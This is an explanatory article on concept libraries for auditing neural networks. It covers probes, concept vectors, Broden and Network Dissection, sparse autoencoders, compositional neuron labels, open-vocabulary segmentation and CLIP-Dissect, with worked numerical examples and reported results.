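# Building large concept libraries for automated model auditing

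## What a concept library is and how an audit uses it

A concept library is a collection of named concepts, each with a definition, examples or both, that researchers use to find out what a neural network represents internally. A concept is anything people can name and recognise in examples, such as a property like "striped", an object, a topic, or a behaviour like flattery. A model audit is a systematic check of a trained model for properties its users or developers should know about. For each concept in the library, the auditor runs examples through the network, records the numbers the network computes along the way, and fits a small classifier that predicts from those numbers whether the concept is present. A computer can repeat this for hundreds or thousands of concepts.

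Some libraries, such as Broden, consist of images that people labelled by hand, while many newer ones consist of texts that language models wrote. An audit covers only the concepts in its library. If a model has learned a property that nobody thought to name, the audit has no test for it and will not detect it. Trust in an audit should therefore depend on the list of concepts as well as on the measurements.

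An auditor could also ask the model directly, but its answers can omit information that its internal computation contains. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which GPT-3.5 said it had no exact figure for the BBC's staff, but gave the figure in response to indirect questions. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared the two methods on environmental, social and governance topics. A simple classifier applied to the internal numbers outscored the model's own response in all twelve combinations of model and topic.

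### Activations, probes and concept vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A single number rarely stands for anything a person could name, because it usually helps encode many concepts at once. Patterns across the whole list are more informative. A probe is a small classifier that uses these patterns to predict whether a concept is present.

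In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for four concepts, including ambition. The sentence "'I aim to reach a million followers this year,' announced Jake confidently" counts as ambitious, while its partner, "'I need the followers to see this,' posted Sarah with certainty," does not. The auditor runs both through Llama-3-8B and keeps the activations at the last token, which by then carry information about the whole sentence. After training on several thousand such sentences, the probe turns the activations of a new sentence into a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as ambition. At layer 15, the probe classified 91% of the test sentences correctly. At the very bottom of the network, where the last token's activations do not yet depend on the other words, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

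A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the ambitious sentences mostly land in one region of that space and the unambitious ones in another, the direction from the unambitious region to the ambitious one is the concept vector for ambition. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network contributes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used linear classifiers to test for concepts chosen by the user. They defined a concept by a set of examples, in some experiments just 30 pictures from a search engine, and trained a classifier to separate these from random pictures. Their "concept activation vector" was the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary.

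All this assumes that networks represent concepts as directions, an idea researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The assumption holds for enough concepts to make simple probes useful, but it may not hold for all of them. Beaglehole and colleagues use a nonlinear method partly because some concepts may depend on several directions together.

### What an entry holds

A full entry has a name, a definition, positive examples and negative examples. The name alone is rarely enough, because one person might count the wish to win the lottery as "ambition" and another might not. Abdelwahab and colleagues' definition excludes it, since the character has to want a goal, a status or a result that comes through effort, skill or courage. Whoever writes the examples or checks their labels follows the definition.

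The negative examples need as much thought as the positive ones, because they determine what the probe learns to distinguish the concept from. Abdelwahab and colleagues wanted negatives with no bearing on ambition, so a sentence about a lazy character would not qualify. Kim and colleagues mostly used random pictures, but they also trained a probe for "striped" against dotted and meshed textures, which gives a finer distinction. A stripe probe trained only against random photographs may well respond to any busy pattern.

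Some negatives are hard negatives, which are chosen to resemble the concept without containing it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting concepts and steering models towards them, makes hard negatives by taking a word related to the concept and using it in an unrelated sense. For example, a probe for ambition that fires on a sentence about a cruise ship named *Ambition* is responding to the word rather than the concept.

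### The audit loop

With entries in hand, the audit goes through the same steps for every concept:

1. Feed the positive and negative examples to the model.
2. Record the activations, at one layer or at all of them, either for the last token or averaged over the text.
3. Fit a probe on part of the examples. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% for this and another 10% for choosing settings.
4. Test the probe on the examples held back, in their case the remaining 20%.
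5. Apply it to new inputs, such as documents, conversations or the model's own output.
6. Report which concepts turned up, where, and how reliable each probe was in testing.

Step 4 is necessary because fitting produces a vector whether or not the model represents the concept. Kim and colleagues pointed out that even a random set of images yields one. To guard against this, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random negatives, and kept a concept only if its measured influence on the model's output stayed consistent across the runs.

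In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic followed these steps with a library of 171 emotions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, so each entry had 1,200 positive texts. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, so the other emotions served as the negatives. Content unrelated to emotion still sometimes affected the scores. To reduce this, the researchers found the main directions in which the model's activations varied on emotionally neutral texts and removed those directions from the emotion vectors.

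They then tried the vectors on large collections of unrelated documents and on prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. In one prompt, the user reports taking a certain amount of Tylenol for back pain. Changing only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, shifted the emotion scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, lists emotion probes among the methods of its welfare assessment.

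### Two simple probes

The difference-in-means probe needs no training beyond taking two averages:

w = (mean activation of the positives) − (mean activation of the negatives)

Here w is the concept vector and h is the activation of a new input. The input's score is the dot product w · h, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

Suppose a toy model computes only two numbers per sentence. Two ambitious sentences give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2). Two unambitious ones give (1, 2) and (1, 4), with mean (1, 3). The concept vector is the difference between the means, (3, −1), and a sentence's score is its dot product with that vector. The ambitious sentences score 8 and 12, the unambitious ones score 1 and −1, and a threshold of 5 separates them. A new sentence at (4, 1) scores 11 and counts as ambitious.

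Logistic regression also ends in a vector, but finds it by trial and correction. The probe computes a probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and training adjusts w and the constant b until p is close to 1 on the positives and close to 0 on the negatives, with the heaviest penalty on confident mistakes.

The two methods can give different directions even when they classify equally well. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark explain why in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studies how models represent true and false statements. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an irrelevant property along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its vector to keep the irrelevant property from interfering, so the vector separates the training examples well but no longer points along the truth direction.

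Marks and Tegmark tested which vector the model's output depends on by adding each one to the activations of false statements and measuring how far the output shifted toward "true", on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the full effect. With probes trained on statements about cities, difference in means scored 0.77 on LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression scored 0.13. On the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

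The choice between difference in means and a logistic probe hardly matters for detection alone. Wu and colleagues tested both on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma-2 models and found no significant difference, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940, respectively.

### Reading a probe's score

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three ambitious sentences score 9, 7 and 4, and three other sentences score 5, 2 and 1. The ambitious sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

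AUROC requires no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes. An auditor who wants a yes-or-no answer has to pick a threshold, and then the false positive rate matters. This is the share of concept-free inputs on which the probe fires. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents contain a concept, and its probe catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It will also fire on 495 of the other 9,900, so roughly 85% of its alarms will be false.

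Wu and colleagues measured this effect with F1, which combines the share of a probe's alarms that are correct with the share of positives it catches. At layer 10 of the smaller Gemma model, the difference-in-means probe had an F1 of 0.918 when half the texts contained the concept and 0.711 when about 1% did. Its AUROC at that layer was 0.948.

Even a probe with few false alarms may be detecting little more than vocabulary. In the AXBENCH tests, a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the emotion library. It repeats the story protocol with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Averages of these vectors were enough to decode the emotions, even on new topics and when the stories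 never named the emotion. A story about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife can contain many words that often occur near "desperate" without using that word.

This is not a serious problem for an audit that only needs to flag texts on some topic. But an auditor who wants to conclude that the model itself represents desperation in some richer sense needs other evidence, such as interventions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "blissful" or "hostile" vector to the activations changed which activities the model preferred, and the word-vector replication does not affect that result.

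### Starting from names or from features

A library starts with names and tests whether each has a counterpart in the model. A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite order. It is a separate network that researchers train, without labels, on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one direction dᵢ per feature:

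x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the feature strengths that keeps the number of active features small. Researchers interpret the features only after training, typically by having a language model read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and propose a description.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The features included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code. The researchers call the list incomplete, and 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

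Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that users must supply the concept to a probe, whereas a sparse autoencoder outputs concepts. They argue that this difference explains the autoencoders' mixed record, since the disappointing results come from tasks where the concept was known in advance. On AXBENCH, one such task, sparse autoencoders averaged an AUROC of 0.695, far below the simple probes. The average rose to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples, rather than the automatic descriptions, to pick the best feature for each concept. This suggests that much of the shortfall came from how the features were described, and that a usable feature often existed under a different description.

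A library of named concepts is a better starting point than a list of unsupervised features for an auditor with a specific worry. Beaglehole and colleagues see the main difficulty of the autoencoder approach as isolating a chosen concept, such as harmfulness, from many unsupervised features. But somebody has to think of a concept before adding it to the library, and a feature list can reveal candidates that the library lacks.

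### Why auditors reuse the examples

A concept vector works only in the model it was computed from. Llama-3-8B computes 4,096 numbers per token and Gemma-2-2B computes 2,304, so a vector from one has the wrong length for the other. A sparse autoencoder is also tied to its model, and training a new one takes a lot of compute. The example sets are text, so they can be reused across models. Abdelwahab and colleagues built each of their four sets once and ran them through seven models from three families.

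Fitting the probes takes comparatively little data and computing time. Beaglehole and colleagues' method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, that method took a median of 12 minutes per model and topic, and a linear probe took about 43 minutes, on three to five consumer graphics cards.

The alternative is to write new examples for each question. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an agent that writes 25 pairs of sentences for each query, with each pair differing only in the concept, then computes a difference-in-means vector and scores the target. Its instructions include a warning that the cost grows in proportion to the number of evaluations. This approach is reasonable for a single question, but when an auditor checks every new release, a changed score may also come from the new examples rather than the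 new model. A fixed example set removes that doubt, though any mistake in it carries over into every later audit.

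## Assembling Broden from human-labelled images

Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", is a library of 1,197 visual concepts, nearly all illustrated by hand-labelled images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled it in *Network Dissection* (2017) to find out what individual parts of image-recognition networks respond to. It is still widely used, according to *CE-FAM* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers through concepts.

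### Merging five datasets

Bau and colleagues built Broden by combining five existing datasets. ADE supplied scenes, objects and parts of objects. Pascal-Context added more objects, Pascal-Part added more parts, OpenSurfaces added materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset added textures. For objects, parts and materials, annotators had marked the pixels that belong to each concept, and these pixels form the concept's mask. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program produced the colour labels by giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names, following earlier research on how people name colours.

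The datasets did not share a vocabulary, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that had a synonym in common, until every concept corresponded to one English word. They excluded 29 overly general synonyms from the matching, such as "machine", which can mean "car" but also many other things. They also ignored words for position, such as "left" and "top". A black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" therefore has three labels in Broden: "cat", "leg" and "black". This process makes examples from different datasets usable together, but it also removes distinctions. For example, an auditor cannot use Broden to test whether a network tells left legs from right ones.

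A concept needed at least 10 images to stay in the library.

| Category | Source | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | ADE, Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Part | ADE, Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | Generated by program | 11 | 59,250 |

The concept counts add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, most likely because some words belong to two categories. For example, "mountain" appears in the published results as both a scene and an object. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) reported 63,305 images in a conference talk on the work.

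Broden's examples are unevenly distributed, with an average of 38 images per scene and more than 59,000 per colour. This became a problem when other researchers wanted to train a network on Broden. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) introduced Broden+, a reworked version that merges similar concepts from different sources. According to *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, the rework also dropped the colours and the rarest concepts. It left 1,002 concepts in 57,095 images, with at least 20 images per concept.

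### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Network Dissection works on convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time. Such a network slides many small pattern detectors over the image. Each detector is a unit, which other papers call a filter or a neuron. Its output is an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the unit's pattern occurs. The method needs no probe. It treats each unit as if its task were to outline one Broden concept and measures how well the unit does:

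1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's own mask.
4. Compare the unit's mask with the mask of every concept and compute a score for the overlap.
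5. If the best score is above 0.04, label the unit with that concept.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU. For unit k and concept c it is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the unit's mask on image x, L_c(x) is the concept's mask, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a set. The numerator is the total number of pixels in both masks, and the denominator is the total number in at least one. Both sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's category, because an image without any material labels, for example, may still show wood.

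Suppose the dataset has two tiny images. The first shows a car that covers 4 pixels. The unit fires on 4 pixels, 3 of them on the car, so the two masks together cover 5 pixels. The second shows a bus that covers 5 pixels. The unit again fires on 4 pixels, 2 of them on the bus, so these masks together cover 7. For "car", the intersection is 3 pixels. The union is the 5 pixels in the first image plus the 4 in the second where the unit fired without a car, which makes 9. The IoU is 3/9, or 0.33. For "bus", it is 2/(4 + 7), or 0.18. Both scores exceed 0.04, and the unit gets the label "car" because that score is higher.

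The threshold in step 2 keeps scores down, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. Suppose a concept fills 5% of all pixels and the unit fires on 0.5% of all pixels. Even if every firing pixel belongs to the concept, the intersection is only a tenth of the union, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.1. Concepts that fill much of the picture therefore score low even when the unit never fires outside them. Bau and colleagues tried other cut-offs and found that they changed how many units received labels but left the ranking of the networks stable.

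### What it found in the networks of 2012 to 2016

Bau and colleagues applied the method to AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, four well-known image networks of those years. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the labels in the first two convolutional layers, while more objects and parts appeared in the fifth and last. Zhou and colleagues reported in the talk that 81 of the 256 units in that last layer were object detectors, for 40 different objects. This version of AlexNet had units that detected cars and roads, although it had been trained only to name the type of place in a photograph, such as a kitchen or a coast, and had never been given labels for those objects.

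The researchers compared networks by counting how many different concepts had a matching unit in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on images of places had detectors for more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, possibly because recognising a scene requires recognising several objects in it. Networks that learned without human labels, for instance by solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no colour.

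A unit's label applies only to the version of the network that the researchers tested. On the website for *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show a unit that detected dogs in an object classifier, then detected waterfalls after the network was retrained on scenes.

To check the labels, the researchers showed raters 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested only units that people could interpret. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's fifth layer and 37% in its first, compared with 91% and 82% of the descriptions written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result in the first layer to the library, whose colours and textures matched only a minority of the units there well. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) break the figures down by type of concept in *Interpreting Deep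 Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, although they accepted 96% of the human descriptions of those texture units.

Broden has 584 objects but only 47 textures, so a shortage of texture names may well explain part of that gap. When the right name is missing, the method either leaves the unit unlabelled or assigns the closest name available. For example, it gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that people described as detecting horizontal lines. The researchers warn that a unit will score poorly if it matches a recognisable concept that Broden lacks, so a missing label is not evidence that a unit is meaningless.

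### Concepts spread over several units

Network Dissection also assumes that a concept has a unit to itself. Bau and colleagues tested this assumption by rotating the activations of AlexNet's last layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserved all the information in the layer, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. They took this as evidence that training tends to line concepts up with single units. A linear probe could read the same concepts from the rotated layer as from the original, but an audit that counted only single-unit detectors would miss most of them.

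Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec* (2018), measured what the single-unit view leaves out. They start from a counting argument. A layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts in a complex scene, so the network must use at least some units in combination. For each Broden concept, they trained a weight for every unit in the layer and predicted the concept's mask from the weighted sum:

M(x; w) = σ(Σ w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])

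The bracket is 1 where unit k exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ converts the sum to a probability, as in logistic regression. A pixel belongs to the predicted mask if the result is above 0.5. The weights w form a concept vector like those produced by linear probes. Fong and Vedaldi trained such vectors for the 682 concepts with pixel masks. They also used vectors to predict only whether a concept appears anywhere in the image, for 1,189 concepts.

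In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 76% of the concepts in the first task and 88% in the second. Even for simple concepts such as colours, it was up to four times better. The number of units needed to outline a concept varied by category, with performance peaking at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For recognising whether an image contained the concept, about 15 units were enough for scenes, and most other categories stopped improving by 50.

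A single unit can also match several concepts. One unit in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15% of the units in the first layer were the best single match for at least 20 different concepts. The label "sheep" would be accurate for the torso unit in some images but misleading as a description of what it does.

The networks trained without human labels gained most from combining units, improving five- to sixfold compared with two- to fourfold for the others. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that these networks spread Broden concepts over more units. So the networks that earlier seemed to have few object detectors probably represented some objects across several units instead.

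The combined vectors did worse than single units mostly on concepts with few examples in Broden. In the last layer, a single unit beat the combination on 133 concepts in the recognition task, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive training images. With so few images, the weights overfit the training set. Broden's minimum of 10 images per concept is enough to compute an IoU for an existing unit, but too low to train a probe with hundreds of weights.

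### Combining labels with AND, OR and NOT

Combining entries is another way to get more out of a fixed list. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, label units with logical formulas over Broden concepts. The mask for "car OR bus" contains every pixel that belongs to either concept. In the two-image example above, this mask shares 5 pixels with the unit's mask, and their union is 12 pixels, so the IoU rises from 0.33 for "car" alone to 0.42. AND keeps only the pixels that two masks share, and NOT excludes a concept's pixels.

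There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which extends the ten best formulas by one concept at each step and keeps the ten best results. They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on places, with 1,105 of Broden's concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts.

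Some of the new labels corrected the old ones. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula, which combined bullrings with baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, scored 0.17. The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% detected some meaningful combination, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated things.

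One unit had the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". From the images, Mu and Andreas recognised it as a detector of vertical rails, a concept that Broden does not contain. The label was a clue to the missing concept, but a person still had to work out what the three things have in common. An OR of unrelated words also doesn't show whether a unit detects one unnamed property or several unrelated things.

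A formula may also not be the best description the library allows. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that provably finds the formula with the highest IoU of all permitted formulas. Where concepts overlap, as "cat", "leg" and "black" do in Broden, 10–40% of the formulas from beam search did not have the highest possible IoU.

All these labels describe only a unit's strongest activations, because of the 0.5% threshold. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide a unit's activations into several ranges, from weak to strong, and search for a separate formula for each.

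### How the choice of images changes the labels

A unit's label depends on the images as well as on the list of names. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet that classifies places, once with Broden's 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with its 10,103 from Pascal. In both runs, 123 units scored high enough for a label. Of these, 69 received very different labels in the two runs, according to the paper's full list (its main text gives 60). Unit 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal, while unit 384's label changed from washing machine to bicycle.

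Only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels, which suggests that few of them respond to both things. In many of the remaining cases, the labels agreed or nearly agreed, as with "plant" and "potted plant".

Concept vectors also changed with the dataset. For 32 concepts that are reasonably common in both collections, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on ADE20K and another on Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC above 0.85. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. As with Marks and Tegmark's probes for truth, this difference matters less for detection than for claims about how the network represents the concept.

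The likely cause is that the two collections contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted simple explanations that predict the network's output from the concepts in an image. The explanation for "hockey arena" used grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when fitted on ADE20K, but plaything and road when fitted on Pascal.

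They advise choosing images that resemble the model's training data, and they propose a test for the match. They retrained only the network's final layer to reproduce the original predictions on the new images, which succeeded 75.7% of the time on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. An explanation that uses only the labelled concepts should do no better than a classifier with access to all of the network's features, so these figures are an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour each collection can explain.

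### Which concepts are learnable and how many people can use

Concept-based explanations often assume that the network first recognises simple things and then combines them, for example using a toilet and a bathtub to recognise a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the parts are easier to learn than the whole. They trained linear classifiers for Broden concepts on the features of an ImageNet network and compared them with the place classifier. Their measure, normalised average precision, is high when images with the concept rank above the others, and it adjusts for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the place categories. Bathroom scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for toilet, 18.8% for shower and 11.1% for bathtub.

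Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the category they explain. But a low probe score does not prove that the network lacks the concept. Many Broden concepts are small objects or have few examples, the same conditions in which Fong and Vedaldi's vectors failed. An audit should therefore report a concept with a poor probe as one the library cannot test on this model, rather than as absent from the model.

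The same researchers asked 125 people to find the concepts in photographs and use them to guess a model's output. Participants who had to check 8 concepts recognised 71.7% of those present and took 17.4 seconds per image. With 32 concepts they recognised 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. Both groups guessed the model's output correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 60% for participants who saw only example images. When asked how many concepts an explanation should have, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64.

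This limit applies to how many concepts to show a person and has little bearing on how many to test. A computer can check thousands, but the auditor then has to select a few for each report, and that selection can leave out something important.

### Replacing human masks with open-vocabulary segmentation

Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice to match the images to the model was hard to follow in 2022. Few image collections have masks because drawing them by hand is expensive, so researchers used Broden because there was little else. Some methods, such as CLIP-Dissect, don't need masks. Open-vocabulary segmentation uses a model to draw them. The user types the name of a concept, and the segmentation model marks the matching pixels, even if its training labels did not include that concept.

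*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses such a model, CAT-Seg, to label units. The user supplies one or more lists of concepts, such as one for whole objects and another for parts. For each list, CAT-Seg assigns every pixel to the most likely concept, and the search for AND, OR and NOT formulas then proceeds as before.

They first tested the method on ADE20K, where human masks exist for comparison. For the strongest activations of a place classifier's 512 units, the average IoU was 0.079 with machine masks and 0.070 with human ones. For the weakest, it was 0.212 and 0.219 respectively. The two methods are about equal on this measure, but each formula is scored against the masks from its own method, so an error that CAT-Seg makes consistently can raise the IoU if the unit responds to the same misleading pattern. For the strongest activations,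 the two sets of formulas had only 56% of their concepts in common. Some disagreements were harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player", but CAT-Seg also mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines.

The benefit is clearer for a network that classifies bird species, because no suitable human masks were available. ADE20K's masks and images produced labels such as "pool table" and "car" for the network's units. Machine masks allowed La Rosa and Gilpin to use bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts. In a study with 100 participants, the resulting labels scored 4.30 out of 5 for relevance to the task, against 1.51 for the labels from ADE20K and 2.59 for those from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary. The fixed-vocabulary model did better on whether the concepts matched the highlighted regions, with 3.83 against 3.32, partly because it often answered "bird",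 which is hard to fault but gives the user almost no information about a bird classifier.

Segmentation models have continued to improve. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. It doubled the accuracy of earlier systems on this task. Its training data has 4 million different concept labels, including hard negatives.

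Machine masks also let researchers check older methods on new images. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how much 103 Broden concepts affect classifiers on COCO-Stuff, a dataset that has no masks for them. They used the Grounded-SAM model to draw the masks, blacked out each concept and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They then compared these effects with the influence scores from Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors, trained on Broden images. For three classifiers, the rank correlation was between 0.03 and 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. On a dataset of faces, where the vectors' training examples came from the same collection as the test images, it was between 0.19 and 0.32. The difference fits Ramaswamy and colleagues' warning about mismatched images, though the two tests also used different concepts.

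Open-vocabulary segmentation makes it easy to add a missing concept once somebody has named it. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a unit that appeared to respond to shop windows. ADE20K has no label for these, so both the human and the machine masks led to related labels such as "trade name". The researchers added the missing names to the list, had CAT-Seg draw new masks, and obtained a formula with a higher IoU. A wrong suggestion would not have made the formula worse, because the search discards a concept that does not improve the match. Visual patterns remain difficult to segment, since segmentation models mostly learn to outline objects. The researchers noticed that shop windows were missing by looking at the images that activated the unit, which is hard to do for every unit in a large network.

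## Taking concept names from word lists, knowledge graphs and language models

Once a segmentation model can outline almost anything with a name, the main limit on a concept library is its list of names. Researchers can take names in bulk from lists of common words, from knowledge graphs or from language models. A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relations between them, such as "a wheel is part of a car".

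The source of the names affects what an audit can find. Suppose an auditor wants to know what a classifier relies on to recognise bicycles. A list of common words contains "bicycle" and thousands of mostly unrelated words. A knowledge graph can supply parts and materials, such as pedals and steel, and a language model may also suggest a helmet or a bike lane. None of these sources is likely to supply a bicycle shop's logo that happened to appear in many of the training photographs.

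### Matching units to common English words

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, label the units of an image network from a plain list of words, without any labelled images. They rely on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a text into another, and its training makes the two vectors similar when the text describes the image. Their dot product therefore measures how well a word fits a picture. The method has three steps:

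1. Run a set of images through CLIP and compute how well each word on the list fits each image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record each unit's average activation on each image.
3. Label each unit with the word that best fits the images on which it fires most strongly, compared with the images of other units.

The comparison in step 3 prevents very general words from winning everywhere. Let p(c | x) be the probability that CLIP assigns to word c for image x, out of all the words on the list. For the set B of images that activate a unit most, p(c | B) is the product of these probabilities. The word's score is

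score(c) = log p(c | B) − λ log p(c)

where p(c) is the average of p(c | B) over all units in the layer and λ is a constant. Suppose a unit fires most strongly on two photographs of cyclists in traffic. CLIP gives "bicycle" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, with product 0.12, and "street" 0.5 and 0.5, with product 0.25. If the averages over the layer are 0.01 for "bicycle" and 0.10 for "street", then with λ = 1 "bicycle" scores log 12, or 2.5, and "street" scores log 2.5, or 0.9. The unit gets the label "bicycle", although "street" fits its images better.

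The final version of the method uses the 100 most activating images and gives slightly more weight to the strongest of them. In a test where the list contained the right names, it labelled 95% of units correctly, while plain cosine similarity between activations and CLIP's scores labelled 16% correctly.

CLIP-Dissect is also fast. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware. Oikarinen and Weng also tested both methods on the output units of a place classifier, using Broden's images and names for both. CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of these units and Network Dissection for 44%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's labels for those images.

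### What changes when the word list changes

Oikarinen and Weng usually used the 20,000 most common English words as their concept list. To measure the effect of the list, they labelled the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit stands for one class, so its correct name is known. They changed the list but not the images, and measured how similar each label was to the true name, with identical names scoring 1.

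| List of names | Average similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet's class names | 0.97 |

Most of the error with common words came from the word list, since the same matching procedure was nearly perfect when the list included the right names. Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts did as well as 3,000 common words, so both the choice and the number of names matter. ImageNet's only bicycle classes are "mountain bike" and "bicycle-built-for-two", and a list of single words cannot match either exactly. An auditor of a hidden layer has no list of correct answers to use instead.

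A list of single words also leaves out many concepts that would matter in an audit, such as "rider without a helmet" or "bicycle on its side". And a frequency list includes words that hardly describe anything visible. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) applied CLIP-Dissect to a classifier of indoor and outdoor scenes, and the labels included "furnished", "municipal" and "mississauga", a city in Canada.

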